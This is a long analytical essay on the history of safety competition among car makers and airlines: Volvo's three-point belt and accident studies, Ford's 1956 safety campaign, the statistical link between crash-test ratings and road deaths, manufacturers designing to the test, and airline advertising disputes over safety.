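In the United States, Volvo introduced its three-point belt in 1963. HISTORY.com's *U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt* (2010) explains that a 1966 law required seat belts in new vehicles from the 1968 model year. The histories of the belt don't give the number of American cars that had three-point belts before the requirement took effect, which would help to separate the effect of the patent from that of the law. The congressional audit office, GAO, later estimated from North Carolina data that deaths and serious injuries were 15 to 25% lower in cars of the 1966 to 1968 model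 years, and 25 to 30% lower in those of 1969 and 1970. Those estimates cover all the safety standards of the period, so they can't isolate the effect of seat belts or of Bohlin's design in particular.

Bohlin provides better evidence that the patent was not the main obstacle. He thought that most three-point belts sold in the 1960s had unacceptable design faults, and that such belts were still common in 1977. Many competitors were selling a worse design even though they could supposedly use the best one for free. Regulation didn't fully solve this, because the official tests examined the belt apart from the car and used a seat and a dummy that Bohlin considered unrealistic. He worried about how many approved belt reels met the specification but were not fit for a real accident.

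Seat belts also protect only the people who wear them. *Lap-Shoulder Restraint Effectiveness in The United States* (1971) found 160 cases in General Motors' accident files in which someone had worn a combined lap and shoulder belt. Of those wearers, 99% had no injury or only a minor one, but Americans rarely used the belts. In Volvo's Swedish accident data, a reel that took up the slack raised belt use by 25%, and a "fasten seat belt" reminder raised it by 64%. Front-seat use then reached about 95% in 1975, the year Swedish law began requiring people in front seats to wear belts.

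The free patent may have helped determine which kind of belt manufacturers eventually chose. Laws and fines seem to have done more to get manufacturers to install belts and people to wear them.

### Bohlin's accident study

Volvo also shared evidence that the belt worked, which may have mattered more than sharing the design. In *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, Bohlin (1967) compared 37,511 belted and unbelted front-seat occupants, mostly in two car models. The belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90%, depending on the speed and the type of injury. Some unbelted occupants died at every speed in the study, but no belted occupant died in an accident below 60 miles per hour.

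Volvo could collect so many cases because it repaired its customers' cars under a guarantee that ran for the first five years. When an owner brought a damaged car to a dealer, a trained Volvo employee took measurements, interviewed the owner and filled in a questionnaire, according to *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973). The same conditions had applied in the 1967 study. A competitor without such a guarantee would have struggled to collect similar data.

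The comparison was observational, so belted and unbelted occupants may have differed in other ways. Only 26% wore belts, and older people wore them more often. Grouping accidents by speed only partly corrects for this. Volvo's later studies also found smaller overall reductions in injuries, of 32% in 1973 and 24% in accidents from 1974 to 1976. Bohlin attributed the lower figures partly to stricter counting, which now included every bruise and scratch, and partly to a sample with more severe accidents. He put the reduction in serious injuries in the latest sample at 68%.

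Retellings have been less accurate. About three-quarters of the three-point belts were not in use, but SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* states that all 37,511 people were wearing one and that none of them died.

Bohlin believed that his study had played a decisive part in the American decision in 1967 to keep a requirement for an upper-body strap in the standard due to take effect in January 1968, and in Australia's move towards compulsory belt wearing in 1969 and 1970. He qualified this with "as far as I understand", and he was not a neutral witness, but his account makes commercial sense. Volvo was already fitting such a belt to all its cars, so the American rule cost it little and required its competitors to catch up. A company that leads on safety can gain from publishing evidence if regulators then make its practice the minimum for everyone.

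### Ford advertises safety

Three years before Volvo introduced its belt, Ford had openly used safety to try to win customers. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes the campaign in detail. Ford had been researching crash injuries since 1951. In one comparison, it matched 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 without, by weight, speed, area of impact and other factors, and found about 60% fewer injuries with belts.

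For the 1956 model year, Ford introduced a set of safety features called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that would collapse slowly under the driver's chest, and a mirror less likely to scatter glass. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16 extra, or $25 with seat belts, and Ford sold both options at cost. Elsewhere, Ronan puts the price of a fitted pair of front belts at about $30. Making belts standard in every car would have cost Ford more than $37.5 million, and the company wasn't sure the public would use them.

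Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to about $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. It sent dealers brochures that compared photographs of crashed Fords and Chevrolets, and a crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television. Within a couple of months General Motors (GM), which had said it would not offer seat belts, decided to sell them as an option. Competition spread this safety feature quickly, without the companies sharing know-how.

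The campaign didn't last. Chevrolet pulled ahead in sales, and in late January 1956 Ford's management ordered less emphasis on safety and more on styling and performance. By late summer, Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Car makers later cited the episode as proof that "safety doesn't sell". They also cited the experience of Nash, which had put seat belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that customers had used only 1,000 of them.

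Ford's own figures suggest otherwise. In a November 1956 press release, Ford compared demand for its new safety options with first-year demand for earlier ones.

| Ford option | First year | Buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | One in seven |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

The table makes safety look more popular than it was, because padding, at $16, was presumably far cheaper than an automatic transmission. Ronan also gives a lower figure for belts, 11.2% of Ford's 1956 models. Demand still surprised the company. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told a congressional committee that buckle makers who had been supplying 50 a month suddenly had to provide 1,000 a day. Across the industry, probably only 5 to 7% of buyers ordered belts.

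The safety campaign doesn't seem to have driven customers away. Ford's share of new registrations rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Some Ford officials believed the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than they expected in a bad year. But it is hard to know how Ford would have done without the campaign, since GM had restyled the Chevrolet that year and Ford had barely changed its cars. McNamara may have turned to safety partly because he had little else to advertise. In a questionnaire, 14% of Ford's 1956 buyers said safety was their main reason for choosing the car, but it is unclear whether the campaign brought in enough new customers to justify a third of the advertising budget.

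Ronan argues that Ford's retreat delayed belts by ten years and caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths, based on Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year. The death toll is much too high because it assumes that every car, old and new, had belts from the start and that everyone wore them. At the 26% wearing rate in Bohlin's study, the same calculation gives about 52,000 deaths, and that still assumes belts in every car on the road.

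### When competitors hold each other back

Car makers also cooperated on seat belts in the 1950s, which nearly stopped belts from spreading. In 1955 their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, set up a committee led by Howard Gandelot, GM's safety engineer, to study belts. According to Ronan, the committee concluded in its report that belts were not essential for safe driving. The committee thought it would be unethical for its engineers to recommend belts until they had proof of a benefit in major collisions, and legally unjustifiable for manufacturers to offer them even as an option.

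Gandelot said that research at Ohio State University had "deeply impressed" the committee. Researchers there had strapped drugged dogs into a drop cage with window-washers' belts across their stomachs and let the cage fall. The tests were poor evidence about people in cars, especially compared with the data Ford already had. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the association never published it.

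If they had accepted it, no car maker would have had to worry about losing customers to a competitor that offered seat belts. A joint position can remove the commercial pressure to improve, which one company's reluctance cannot do, and it can look like responsible caution.

The car makers' association also helped to block a common standard for belts. In November 1954 the American Standards Association met with 43 belt manufacturers and others to begin writing one, but the car makers' association called the work premature and the project ended without a standard. Early in 1956, Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt and found that two-thirds fell below minimum performance standards. The failures included belts sold as options on Chevrolets, Pontiacs, Studebakers and Packards. Buyers could not tell a good belt from a bad one by looking at it, so the problem Akerlof described in the used car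 market also affected a product whose only purpose is safety.

Over the same period, Ford and Chrysler cooperated in a more useful way. Ford offered money to Cornell University's crash-injury project, but the project's director refused it because funding from one company might make the results look biased. A Ford engineer then arranged for the director to meet executives at Chrysler and GM. GM declined to contribute, but Chrysler matched Ford's grant, and between 1955 and 1957 the two companies paid $600,000, half of the project's budget. They were paying an outsider to find out whether belts worked, rather than deciding the answer with their competitors as they could on the trade body's committee.

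GM may also have helped to end Ford's campaign. Ronan repeats claims by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader that GM executives telephoned Ford's head of sales and appealed to Ford managers who had once worked for GM. They reportedly complained that talk of crashes would put people off driving and hurt every manufacturer. Nader was one of GM's fiercest critics, so his account needs support from other evidence. But the motive is plausible and resembles the airlines' reluctance to mention crashes.

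### Airbags and the limits of one company's data

By the 1970s car makers faced pressure to provide "passive" protection, which works without the occupant doing anything. Bohlin said the American rules on it worried manufacturers. In 1973 General Motors announced that it aimed to sell 50,000 large cars with airbags in the 1974 model year.

Volvo first tried to meet the requirement with an ordinary three-point belt anchored in the door. A panel of users liked it, but NHTSA ruled that it wasn't passive. Volvo then ran a small airbag trial with the insurer Allstate, using about 100 cars over roughly two years. Six of the cars had an accident, and only one accident was severe enough to set off the airbags. All four people in that car had minor injuries.

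An engineer can learn almost nothing from one deployment about whether airbags save lives. Bohlin sensibly concluded that Volvo needed much more experience before deciding. The company had thousands of accident records for belts because its cars had carried them since 1959, but it had to start again with airbags. A trial this small is a good reason to pool results with competitors. The lack of airbag data also explains why a company with a strong belt might be slow to favour airbags, since its knowledge and much of its reputation concerned belts.

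### Project E.V.A. and the company's own history

In 2019, sixty years after introducing the belt, Volvo Cars announced a digital library of its safety research and urged other manufacturers to use it. News is my Business' *Volvo Cars marks 60 years of sharing safety knowledge* reports that the initiative, Project E.V.A. (Equal Vehicles for All), also drew attention to inequality in car safety development. Volvo argues that manufacturers should protect people of every size and shape, not only those who resemble the average crash-test dummy.

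The library makes research easier to find, but some of that research was already public. Bohlin presented his 1977 review at a conference in Melbourne, and the Society of Automotive Engineers published his 1967 study. The database behind the papers is probably more valuable. Volvo Cars says it covers more than 50,000 crashed cars and 80,000 occupants. In its descriptions of the library, Volvo offers research and insights but not the individual case records. A competitor can learn from the published findings which injuries to worry about, but it would need the records to investigate its own questions.

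Volvo had already used its crash data for decades before releasing it. Volvo Cars' *40 years in the service of safety* (2010) says that many of the company's safety systems built on what its accident researchers had learned. Old crash data can still help a manufacturer that has none. But because Volvo had already built products from its research, it gave up much less of its competitive advantage than it would have by sharing the research beforehand.

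Companies tend to write their own safety histories, and they have reason to emphasize the successes. Almost everything in print about the free belt patent comes from Volvo or from people repeating its account. Ford supplied the sales figures that make its campaign look successful, while the account of GM's pressure on Ford comes largely from GM's critics. Other companies may have given away a design, gained nothing and quietly stopped doing it. They would have had little reason to publicize this, so famous cases can't show how often giving away a design benefits a company.

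Patent dates, registration figures and GM's reversal on belts are harder to embellish, because they don't depend on how a company wants people to see it. For the Volvo patent, a dated licence or letter from another car maker's archive would be stronger evidence than Volvo's anniversary pages.

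## Statistical studies of crash-test ratings

Crash-test ratings are better evidence than company histories of whether competition on safety usually protects people, because statisticians can compare deaths in models with good and bad scores. The ratings also provide a dated record of how car makers respond when testers add a new kind of crash.

### From dummies to ratings

The first American safety standards for cars took effect in 1968. NHTSA began its New Car Assessment Program in the late 1970s to help buyers compare cars, according to a history by IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The program's frontal tests began with the 1979 model year, and NHTSA started presenting the results as stars with the 1994 models, according to *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995). IIHS, a non-profit that insurers have historically funded, started its own crash tests in 1995 to push car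 makers beyond the federal requirements. In Europe, Euro NCAP (2025) dates its first published results to 1997.

The IIHS side test shows how a crash becomes a rating. In the original version, a 1,500 kg barrier, about as high as the front of an SUV, hits the driver's side of a stationary car at 50 km/h. Two dummies the size of a small woman sit in the driver's seat and the seat behind it, as Teoh and Lund explain in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011). *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes the scoring. IIHS grades each measurement as good, acceptable, marginal or poor, and each body region gets the grade of its worst measurement. IIHS grades the car's structure by the distance between the middle of the driver's seat and the pillar between the front and rear doors after the crash. It then gives demerits for grades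 below good, and the total decides the overall rating.

IIHS later introduced a tougher side test, which it planned to use as the only side test for its awards from 2023. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that the 2021–22 Mazda CX-5 earned "good" overall even though it got "acceptable" for the driver's chest and "good" for everything else.

NHTSA adds a step by turning the dummy's measurements into a chance of injury. Until 2011, a car's frontal stars depended on the chance of a serious injury to the head or the chest. Suppose the readings implied a 10% chance of a serious head injury and an 8% chance of a serious chest injury, and that the two were independent. The chance of at least one would be

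$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.92) = 0.172$$

or about 17%, and NHTSA would give the number of stars that matched that level of risk. In 2011 it added more kinds of injury, stricter thresholds, a smaller dummy and a side crash into a pole.

Testers have to keep making their tests harder because car makers learn to pass them. In the IIHS side test, 17% of vehicles earned a good rating in 2003, and all of them did in 2010. When every car earns the same rating, buyers can't use it to find a safer one, and car makers have no lead to advertise. IIHS added a harder frontal test in 2012. More recently, according to The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers’ Butts, And It’s Not The One*, an updated version of its older frontal test has given car makers the most trouble. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP's 2025 InReview* announced a new European framework for 2026, with separate stages for safe driving,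 crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash.

### Ratings and deaths on the road

Congress asked NHTSA in the early 1990s to find out whether its crash-test scores predicted real injuries. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane 1994) studied 396 collisions between two cars of the 1979 to 1991 model years. In each, both drivers wore seat belts, at least one died, and NHTSA had tested both models or close equivalents.

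Kahane chose head-on collisions because both cars are then in the same crash, so it hardly matters if one driver was speeding. The cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex still matter a great deal. Kahane's formulas predict that if 50-year-old women driving 2,500-pound cars collide with 20-year-old men driving 3,000-pound cars, 10.8 times as many women as men will die. He therefore used these three factors to calculate how many deaths to expect in each group of cars, then compared the actual deaths with that number.

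In 125 of the collisions, one car's dummy had recorded a chest deceleration above 56 g (56 times the acceleration due to gravity) and the other's had not. In the cars with the worse scores, 80 drivers died, although Kahane expected only 68.2 deaths. In the others, 74 died and he expected 77.6. The drivers of the better cars therefore had a risk of death lower by

$$1 - \frac{74/80}{77.6/68.2} = 0.19$$

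or 19%. When Kahane combined the scores for the head, chest and legs, the difference between good and poor cars of equal weight was 20 to 25%.

These figures are probably a little high. Kahane picked 56 g because it gave the largest difference for a sample of about that size, and he judged his combined score on the same deaths he had used to set its weights. Many other cut-offs also gave a statistically significant difference, so the link doesn't depend on his choice of 56 g. Drivers of cars with low leg loads were 20% less likely to die, even though leg injuries alone are rarely fatal. Kahane suggests that well-designed cars tend to do well on every measurement. If so, a good score is partly a sign of a careful manufacturer, and a manufacturer that improved only the score would save fewer lives than his results imply.

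GAO, Congress's auditor, was less confident in the program. Its *Highway Safety* (1995) also found a statistically significant relationship between death rates and the injuries that the tests predicted. But GAO questioned whether repeated tests of the same car would give consistent results, and warned that unreliable scores could mislead buyers.

In Sweden, Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?*, used police reports of collisions between two cars from 1994 to early 2000. They compared injuries to the driver of a rated car with injuries to the other driver, using the ratio

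$$R = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{x_1 + x_3}$$

where $x_1$ is the number of crashes that injured both drivers, $x_2$ the number that injured only the driver of the rated car, and $x_3$ the number that injured only the other driver. A lower ratio means a safer car. Counting only severe and fatal injuries, three-star cars had a ratio of $(68+59)/(68+140) = 0.61$, and two-star cars had a ratio of 0.92.

On those raw figures, the three-star cars were 34% safer, but they also weighed 190 kg more on average. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kg changed the risk by 7%. After they adjusted for weight, the ratios were 0.75 and 0.89, which reduces the advantage to 16%. Four-star cars come out 21% safer than two-star cars, though only 59 crashes with severe or fatal injuries involved a four-star car. Lie and Tingvall's summary, that three- and four-star cars were about 30% safer than two-star or unrated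 ones, therefore overstates the advantage that weight doesn't explain.

Lie and Tingvall found no clear difference in minor injuries, a category in which police often include neck injuries, even though these can cause lasting pain. They also warned against using star ratings to predict how a particular model will perform, since a car designed only to do well in the test might not do well on the road.

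Researchers have found both larger and smaller effects for IIHS ratings. In Farmer's *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), the estimated effect varies with the comparison. In head-on crashes between rated vehicles, the odds of death were about 74% lower for the driver of a good-rated vehicle than for the driver of a poor-rated one, with a plausible range of 28 to 91%. In two-vehicle crashes between similar vehicles, the difference was 34% and not statistically significant.

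Teoh and Lund studied crashes from 2000 to 2009 in which something hit the driver's side of the car. They found 92 driver deaths per 100,000 such crashes, as estimated from police reports, in good-rated vehicles and 347 in poor-rated ones. After they adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 70% less likely to die. Every vehicle in the study had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so the airbags alone can't explain the difference. The grade for the car's structure predicted deaths better than any other part of the rating, while the grade for head and neck injuries didn't predict them.

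The newer frontal test has a much weaker link with deaths. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The newer test isn't necessarily worse, because almost every new car already did well in the older frontal test by 2012, so the new rating could only capture the remaining differences between cars. The study also counted deaths in all frontal crashes, while the test covers only those that hit a corner of the car.

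Kahane worked for NHTSA, and Teoh and Lund worked for IIHS, so they were evaluating their own employers' ratings. But testers can't easily skew police records of deaths in their own favour, and the Swedish researchers found a similar pattern in different data. Raters of AI companies' safety frameworks have no comparable record of deaths to check their grades against.

### The careful driver problem

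A buyer who worries about crashes may choose a highly rated car and also drive it more carefully. If so, careful driving saves some of the lives that the car seems to save. Comparing two cars in the same crash helps, but Liu and colleagues doubt that it solves the problem, because the faster car may fare worse after the first impact.

Liu and colleagues used rating thresholds to separate the effect of safer cars from the effect of safer drivers. Two cars may differ by a millimetre in one crash measurement and fall on either side of a threshold. They protect people almost equally well, but only one gets the better rating, and most buyers never see the measurement. If drivers of the better-rated car die less often than its measurements would predict, the difference probably comes from the drivers. Using American data, Liu and colleagues estimated that driving habits alone made drivers of cars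 with an IIHS safety award about 22% less likely to die. In a separate set of records, award-winning cars were 7% less likely to have an accident of any severity. The crash measurements still mattered more than the award, so safer drivers explain only part of the link between ratings and deaths.

Model year causes a similar problem, since newer cars usually have better scores but also have better brakes and headlights and are driven on better roads. To deal with this, Liu and colleagues used the fact that car makers do a major redesign only about every five years. The 2010 and 2014 Ford Taurus, for example, are nearly the same car, so if the 2014 model has fewer deaths in 2014 than the 2010 model had in 2010, the drop is due to better roads.

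Once the analysis included the crash measurements, more recently designed cars were no longer clearly safer than older designs. The tests may measure most of what matters or, less reassuringly, manufacturers may have improved little that the tests didn't measure. The result is consistent with both explanations, and it is only an absence of clear evidence, so it doesn't show which is right.

Thresholds also discard information that could save lives. Mueller describes an analysis of side crashes from 2000 to 2016 in which each measurement's level was linked to the risk of death, so a car that only just passes is less safe than one that passes easily. When Liu and colleagues simulated showing buyers a continuous score instead of an award, driver deaths fell by 7.4%, or by 5.2% if car makers adjusted their prices. The simulation assumes that buyers would understand a precise score as readily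 as an award, which seems optimistic.

Frontal crash-test ratings leave out the effect of a car's weight because a crash into a fixed barrier resembles a collision with a car of the same weight. The scores therefore can't show that a heavy car usually protects its own occupants better. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, argue that this is a good thing. They cite earlier estimates that an extra 1,000 pounds can raise the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 46 or 47%. If ratings rewarded weight, buyers would choose heavier cars to protect themselves from everyone else's heavier cars, and much of the safety they gained would come from putting other people on the road at greater risk.

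### Sales and redesigns

Ratings do seem to sell cars. Duong and Scott studied registrations of new vehicles in Texas from 2014 to 2019. They used the fact that IIHS changes the requirements for its Top Safety Pick award almost every year, so cars with the same test results may win the award in one year and miss it in another. The award raised demand for a model by about 11%. For a typical model with 0.6% of the market, that would be a rise to about 0.66%. Duong and Scott point out that not all of the increase comes from buyers who read ratings, because manufacturers and dealers advertise the award.

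IIHS has reported larger effects from surveys of car dealers, but these are weaker evidence. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* reports that, among dealers who gave sales figures, S60 sales rose 41% from the week before the first results of IIHS's 2012 frontal test were announced to the week after. One week is a short time in the car market, and dealers with good news may have been more likely to reply. *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* gives a 14% rise for the Subaru Forester, while dealers reported a 2% fall for the Jeep Patriot. Lund, then president of IIHS, concluded that "safety sells", the opposite of the lesson that car makers had drawn from Ford's 1956 campaign.

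The effect on prices is less clear. Manufacturers publish their list prices before IIHS announces its awards, so an award can't affect the first list price unless the manufacturer expected to win, though it could still affect later discounts. In a simulation based on a model of demand, Liu and colleagues predicted that a continuous score would lower prices by about 10% for cars it revealed to be much less safe than buyers had believed.

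Liu and colleagues also estimated how much a manufacturer would gain if buyers recognised a model as safe. Over the first two years of sales, the median gain was about $48 million before subtracting fixed development costs, and the middle half of models ranged from $17 million to $128 million. These sums help explain why a firm might want to protect its safety engineering. They also vary so much between models that a single threshold will give some manufacturers a strong reason to improve and others hardly any.

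Although cars take years to design, manufacturers have responded relatively quickly to new tests. When IIHS introduced its first frontal test in 1995, fewer than 20% of vehicles earned a good rating, and by 2012 almost all did, according to an IIHS report quoted in Collision Repair's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*. IIHS then introduced the small overlap test, in which only a quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph, so the impact misses most of the structure that normally absorbs it. Some vehicles that had won safety awards got poor ratings in the new test. Within four years, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016).

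Most of these improvements had to wait for a redesign. Liu and colleagues found that a model without a major redesign started to earn a safety award only about 3% of the time, compared with 14% for a newly redesigned one. A manufacturer may know how to fix a car but wait several years to do it, because changing the frame in the middle of a production run costs too much.

It is harder to tell how many lives the tests themselves have saved. Kahane found that the risk of death for belted drivers in head-on crashes fell by 20 to 25% between the 1979 and 1991 model years, while test scores also improved, but he said his study couldn't show how much of this was due to the program. Manufacturers were also responding to new laws in those years, and would have learned something about crashes without the program. IIHS ratings were likewise only one influence on the adoption of side airbags, since car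 makers had jointly committed to fitting them and federal rules were coming.

### The untested side

IIHS ran its small overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. By 2016 its engineers suspected that some manufacturers had strengthened only that side, so they ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses in driver- and passenger-side IIHS* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016), presented at a conference on injury research, reports that only one of the seven did well enough for a good rating.

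| Model | Passenger-side result | Did the two sides look different? | Damage to the cabin compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | No | Slightly worse |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | No | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | No | Slightly worse |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | No | Much worse |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Yes | 10 inches more intrusion |
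| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | No | Much worse |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Yes | 13 inches more intrusion |

The Rogue's door-hinge pillar tore off, and the RAV4's door opened. The Forester and the Mazda are more worrying in one way, because their two sides looked the same even after engineers removed the bumper covers. IIHS thought the manufacturers had probably used a different material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side alone, which neither a buyer nor a reviewer would have noticed.

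Not every difference between the driver's and passenger's sides is evidence of designing to the test. Cars are never perfectly symmetrical, and the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's side. Results also vary a little between tests. The Encore lost its good rating because a dummy's head slid between two airbags, not because of a weaker frame. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that would let them improve more models quickly.

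IIHS also put two of the SUVs, the CR-V and the RAV4, through its older frontal test on the passenger's side, and both did about as well as they had on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that many models sell worldwide, and that countries where people drive on the left test the other side of the car in a similar crash. Only IIHS tested the small overlap crash, so manufacturers had no such reason to protect both sides in it. The RAV4's right side did well in the older test but poorly in the small overlap test, which is hard to explain except by which sides testers had been checking in each type of crash.

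IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017. Vehicles with a passenger-side rating that year averaged 2.3 on that side, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good), while the average on the driver's side was 3.4. Ford had reinforced the driver's side of its 2017 Escape but not the passenger's side, and the car got a poor passenger-side rating, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). More than 1,600 right-front passengers had died in frontal crashes in 2014.

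The multitask model predicts that a partial rating can draw effort away from whatever it leaves out. The small overlap results support a milder claim, that manufacturers improved the driver's side and neglected the passenger's. The results don't include a comparison of the passenger's side before and after the redesigns, so passengers may have missed an improvement rather than lost protection they already had.

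The clustering of results near scoring thresholds is another sign that carmakers design to the test. Liu and colleagues examined the four measurements in the IIHS side test on which cars had scored worst in 2005. For two of them, door-pillar position and rib compression, many cars' results were just better than a threshold. By 2015 the clustering was more obvious at the threshold for the top grade. Engineers had evidently worked out how much protection a "good" grade required and provided little more.

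In both cases the tester could respond by changing the test. According to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017), IIHS wanted manufacturers to use what they had learned on the driver's side to protect passengers too. But IIHS took five years to start rating the passenger side, and meanwhile people bought cars with good ratings that covered only the driver's side.

### Quoting a rating

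A five-star car gets no credit for safety beyond the fifth star, so its manufacturer has a reason to invent a finer score, as Tesla did with its 5.4 stars. Liu and colleagues would like testers to publish something like decimals, which lends some support to Tesla's idea, but an outside body would calculate their score for every car by the same method. If GAO was right to doubt that repeated tests give consistent results, a decimal might suggest more precision than one crash can support.

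IIHS awards are easy to misread even if the advertiser quotes them correctly. The requirements change almost every year, so an award may not mean the same thing from one year to the next. For example, one of the eight tests counted towards the award for the 2019 model year but not for 2018. Liu and colleagues note that IIHS didn't make these changes prominent, so a typical buyer may not have known about them. They also found that buyers seem to look only at the award, although the detailed ratings are available.

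The higher award, Top Safety Pick+, typically depended on optional features. A dealer can therefore truthfully advertise that a model won it and then sell someone a version without those features. NHTSA's rules on quoting its own ratings don't cover this problem. The simplest remedy would be for every advertisement to give the year of the award and the winning car's equipment.

### What rivals can learn from a score

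Crash-test programs make two of the five kinds of safety knowledge public, whether or not manufacturers want to share them. These are the test method and the results, down to the dummy's measurements. Duong and Scott downloaded results for their study through a public IIHS data service. Manufacturers still keep private their computer models, their failed prototypes and their reasons for choosing one design over another. They also keep the results of their own crash tests, some of which GAO compared with NHTSA's when it checked the reliability of the American program.

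Testers can also pass on some engineering knowledge. Mueller studied how manufacturers had improved their cars for the small overlap test and found that the most common change was strengthening the occupant compartment. A competitor can learn from this which part of the car to work on first, but not how the manufacturer limited the added weight and cost.

There is good evidence that manufacturers learn from their own published results. In 2025, for example, a Euro NCAP test revealed a faulty seat latch in a family hatchback, and the manufacturer redesigned the parts and recalled cars it had already sold. The evidence that manufacturers learn from their rivals' results is much weaker. Thirteen manufacturers improved their cars within four years of the small overlap test, but they could equally have copied the early leaders or worked out separately how to pass the test.

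The long gap between redesigns makes it possible to test whether manufacturers learn from their rivals. Some happen to finish a new design just before a rival publishes an excellent result, and others start theirs just after. If the second group did better on the same test and used structures like the rival's, that would be evidence of learning. None of these studies compares the two groups.

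## Market evidence and advertising disputes in aviation

Airlines have no crash-test star ratings to quote, and Linshi found in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (2015) that few of their slogans stress safety. At the time, Delta's slogan was "Keep Climbing" and JetBlue's was "You Above All".

Airlines in the 1930s and 1940s advertised their safety records openly because many people were afraid to fly. In 1929, crashes killed 61 people in the United States, or about one for every million passenger miles, according to Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn't safe*, a blog post on airline advertising. The rate is now closer to one death for every two billion. John Frederick, a marketing professor, wrote in 1942 that surveys showed fear was the main thing keeping people from flying, with cost a distant second. Airlines were competing with trains at least as much as with each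 other, and fear of flying kept customers away from all of them.

### The low-level airway

In the early years of coast-to-coast flying, American Airlines' main route ran from Newark through Washington, Memphis and Fort Worth and then along the Mexican border. The airline's new advertising agency ran large advertisements that showed a girl in a bathing suit and asked whether there was a low-level airway to California through "Southern Sunshine". They gave the average altitude of American's southern routes as 1,101 feet.

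W. A. Patterson, the president of United Air Lines, thought the advertisement presented American as safer as well as more comfortable. According to Time, this broke an industry custom that existed because a customer who hears that one airline's route is needlessly risky may take a train instead of another airline.

Patterson waited two weeks, then bought a large advertisement in the Chicago Tribune. He pointed out that the Rocky Mountains stretch from Canada to Mexico, so every airline had to cross them to reach California. He claimed that United flew over fewer miles of mountains than American did, and that the highest point on United's route was lower, "based on a normal airway width". American's vice-president denied that his airline's route had the higher peak.

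Both companies had chosen convenient measures. An average altitude is a poor guide to the mountains along a route, since a long flat stretch brings it down. Patterson's "normal" airway was narrower than the official one, which the Department of Commerce defined as 50 miles wide, or 25 miles on each side of the centre line. A United plane had crashed that October near Hayden's Peak, a 12,473-foot mountain about 24 miles south of the centre of United's lane. The peak was therefore just inside the official airway but outside Patterson's. Because no outside body set a common measure, a careful reader of both advertisements would have learned mainly that airliners sometimes hit mountains, and little about how the two routes compared.

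The two airlines' presidents then had dinner together and settled the dispute. Time expected American to stop mentioning its low-level route and go back to advertising speed, comfort and hostesses. Like the car makers on the seat belt committee in the 1950s, the airlines had agreed on how much to use safety in selling. The public probably lost nothing in this case, because the suppressed claim was a poor one, but the same sort of agreement could just as easily suppress a good claim.

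### Why airlines keep quiet

People in the industry usually say that talk of safety frightens passengers. Andy Trinchero, an aviation marketing executive quoted by Linshi, thinks people don't want to hear about it. The security expert Glen Winn traces airlines' current silence about safety to Pan Am, which advertised itself in the late 1980s as the safest and most secure airline while terrorists were threatening U.S. flights across the Atlantic. A bomb then destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 and killed 270 people. The bombing may have made airlines more careful about mentioning safety, but it can't have started the custom of avoiding the subject, which was already old when American and United had their dispute over mountains.

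The best-known failure is an advertisement that Pacific Air Lines ran in the New York Times on 28 April 1967. The comedian Stan Freberg wrote it to bring some honesty to airline advertising. Within days, the airline's vice-president of marketing and its director of advertising had lost their jobs over it. Fly the Branded Skies reports that Pacific merged with two other carriers for reasons that had little to do with advertising, contrary to the common claim that the advertisement bankrupted the airline. The episode shows that managers believed the advertisement was harmful, but not that passengers stayed away, because no one gives any traffic figures.

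Airlines that did advertise safety in the 1990s were often responding to a crash, either their own or another carrier's. After a crash at ValuJet, a discount carrier, the public began to lump Kiwi International, another discount carrier, together with it. Kiwi responded by advertising its "perfect safety record". A few years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety in the United States, shut Kiwi down for safety violations. USAir advertised its new safety measures after a string of its own crashes.

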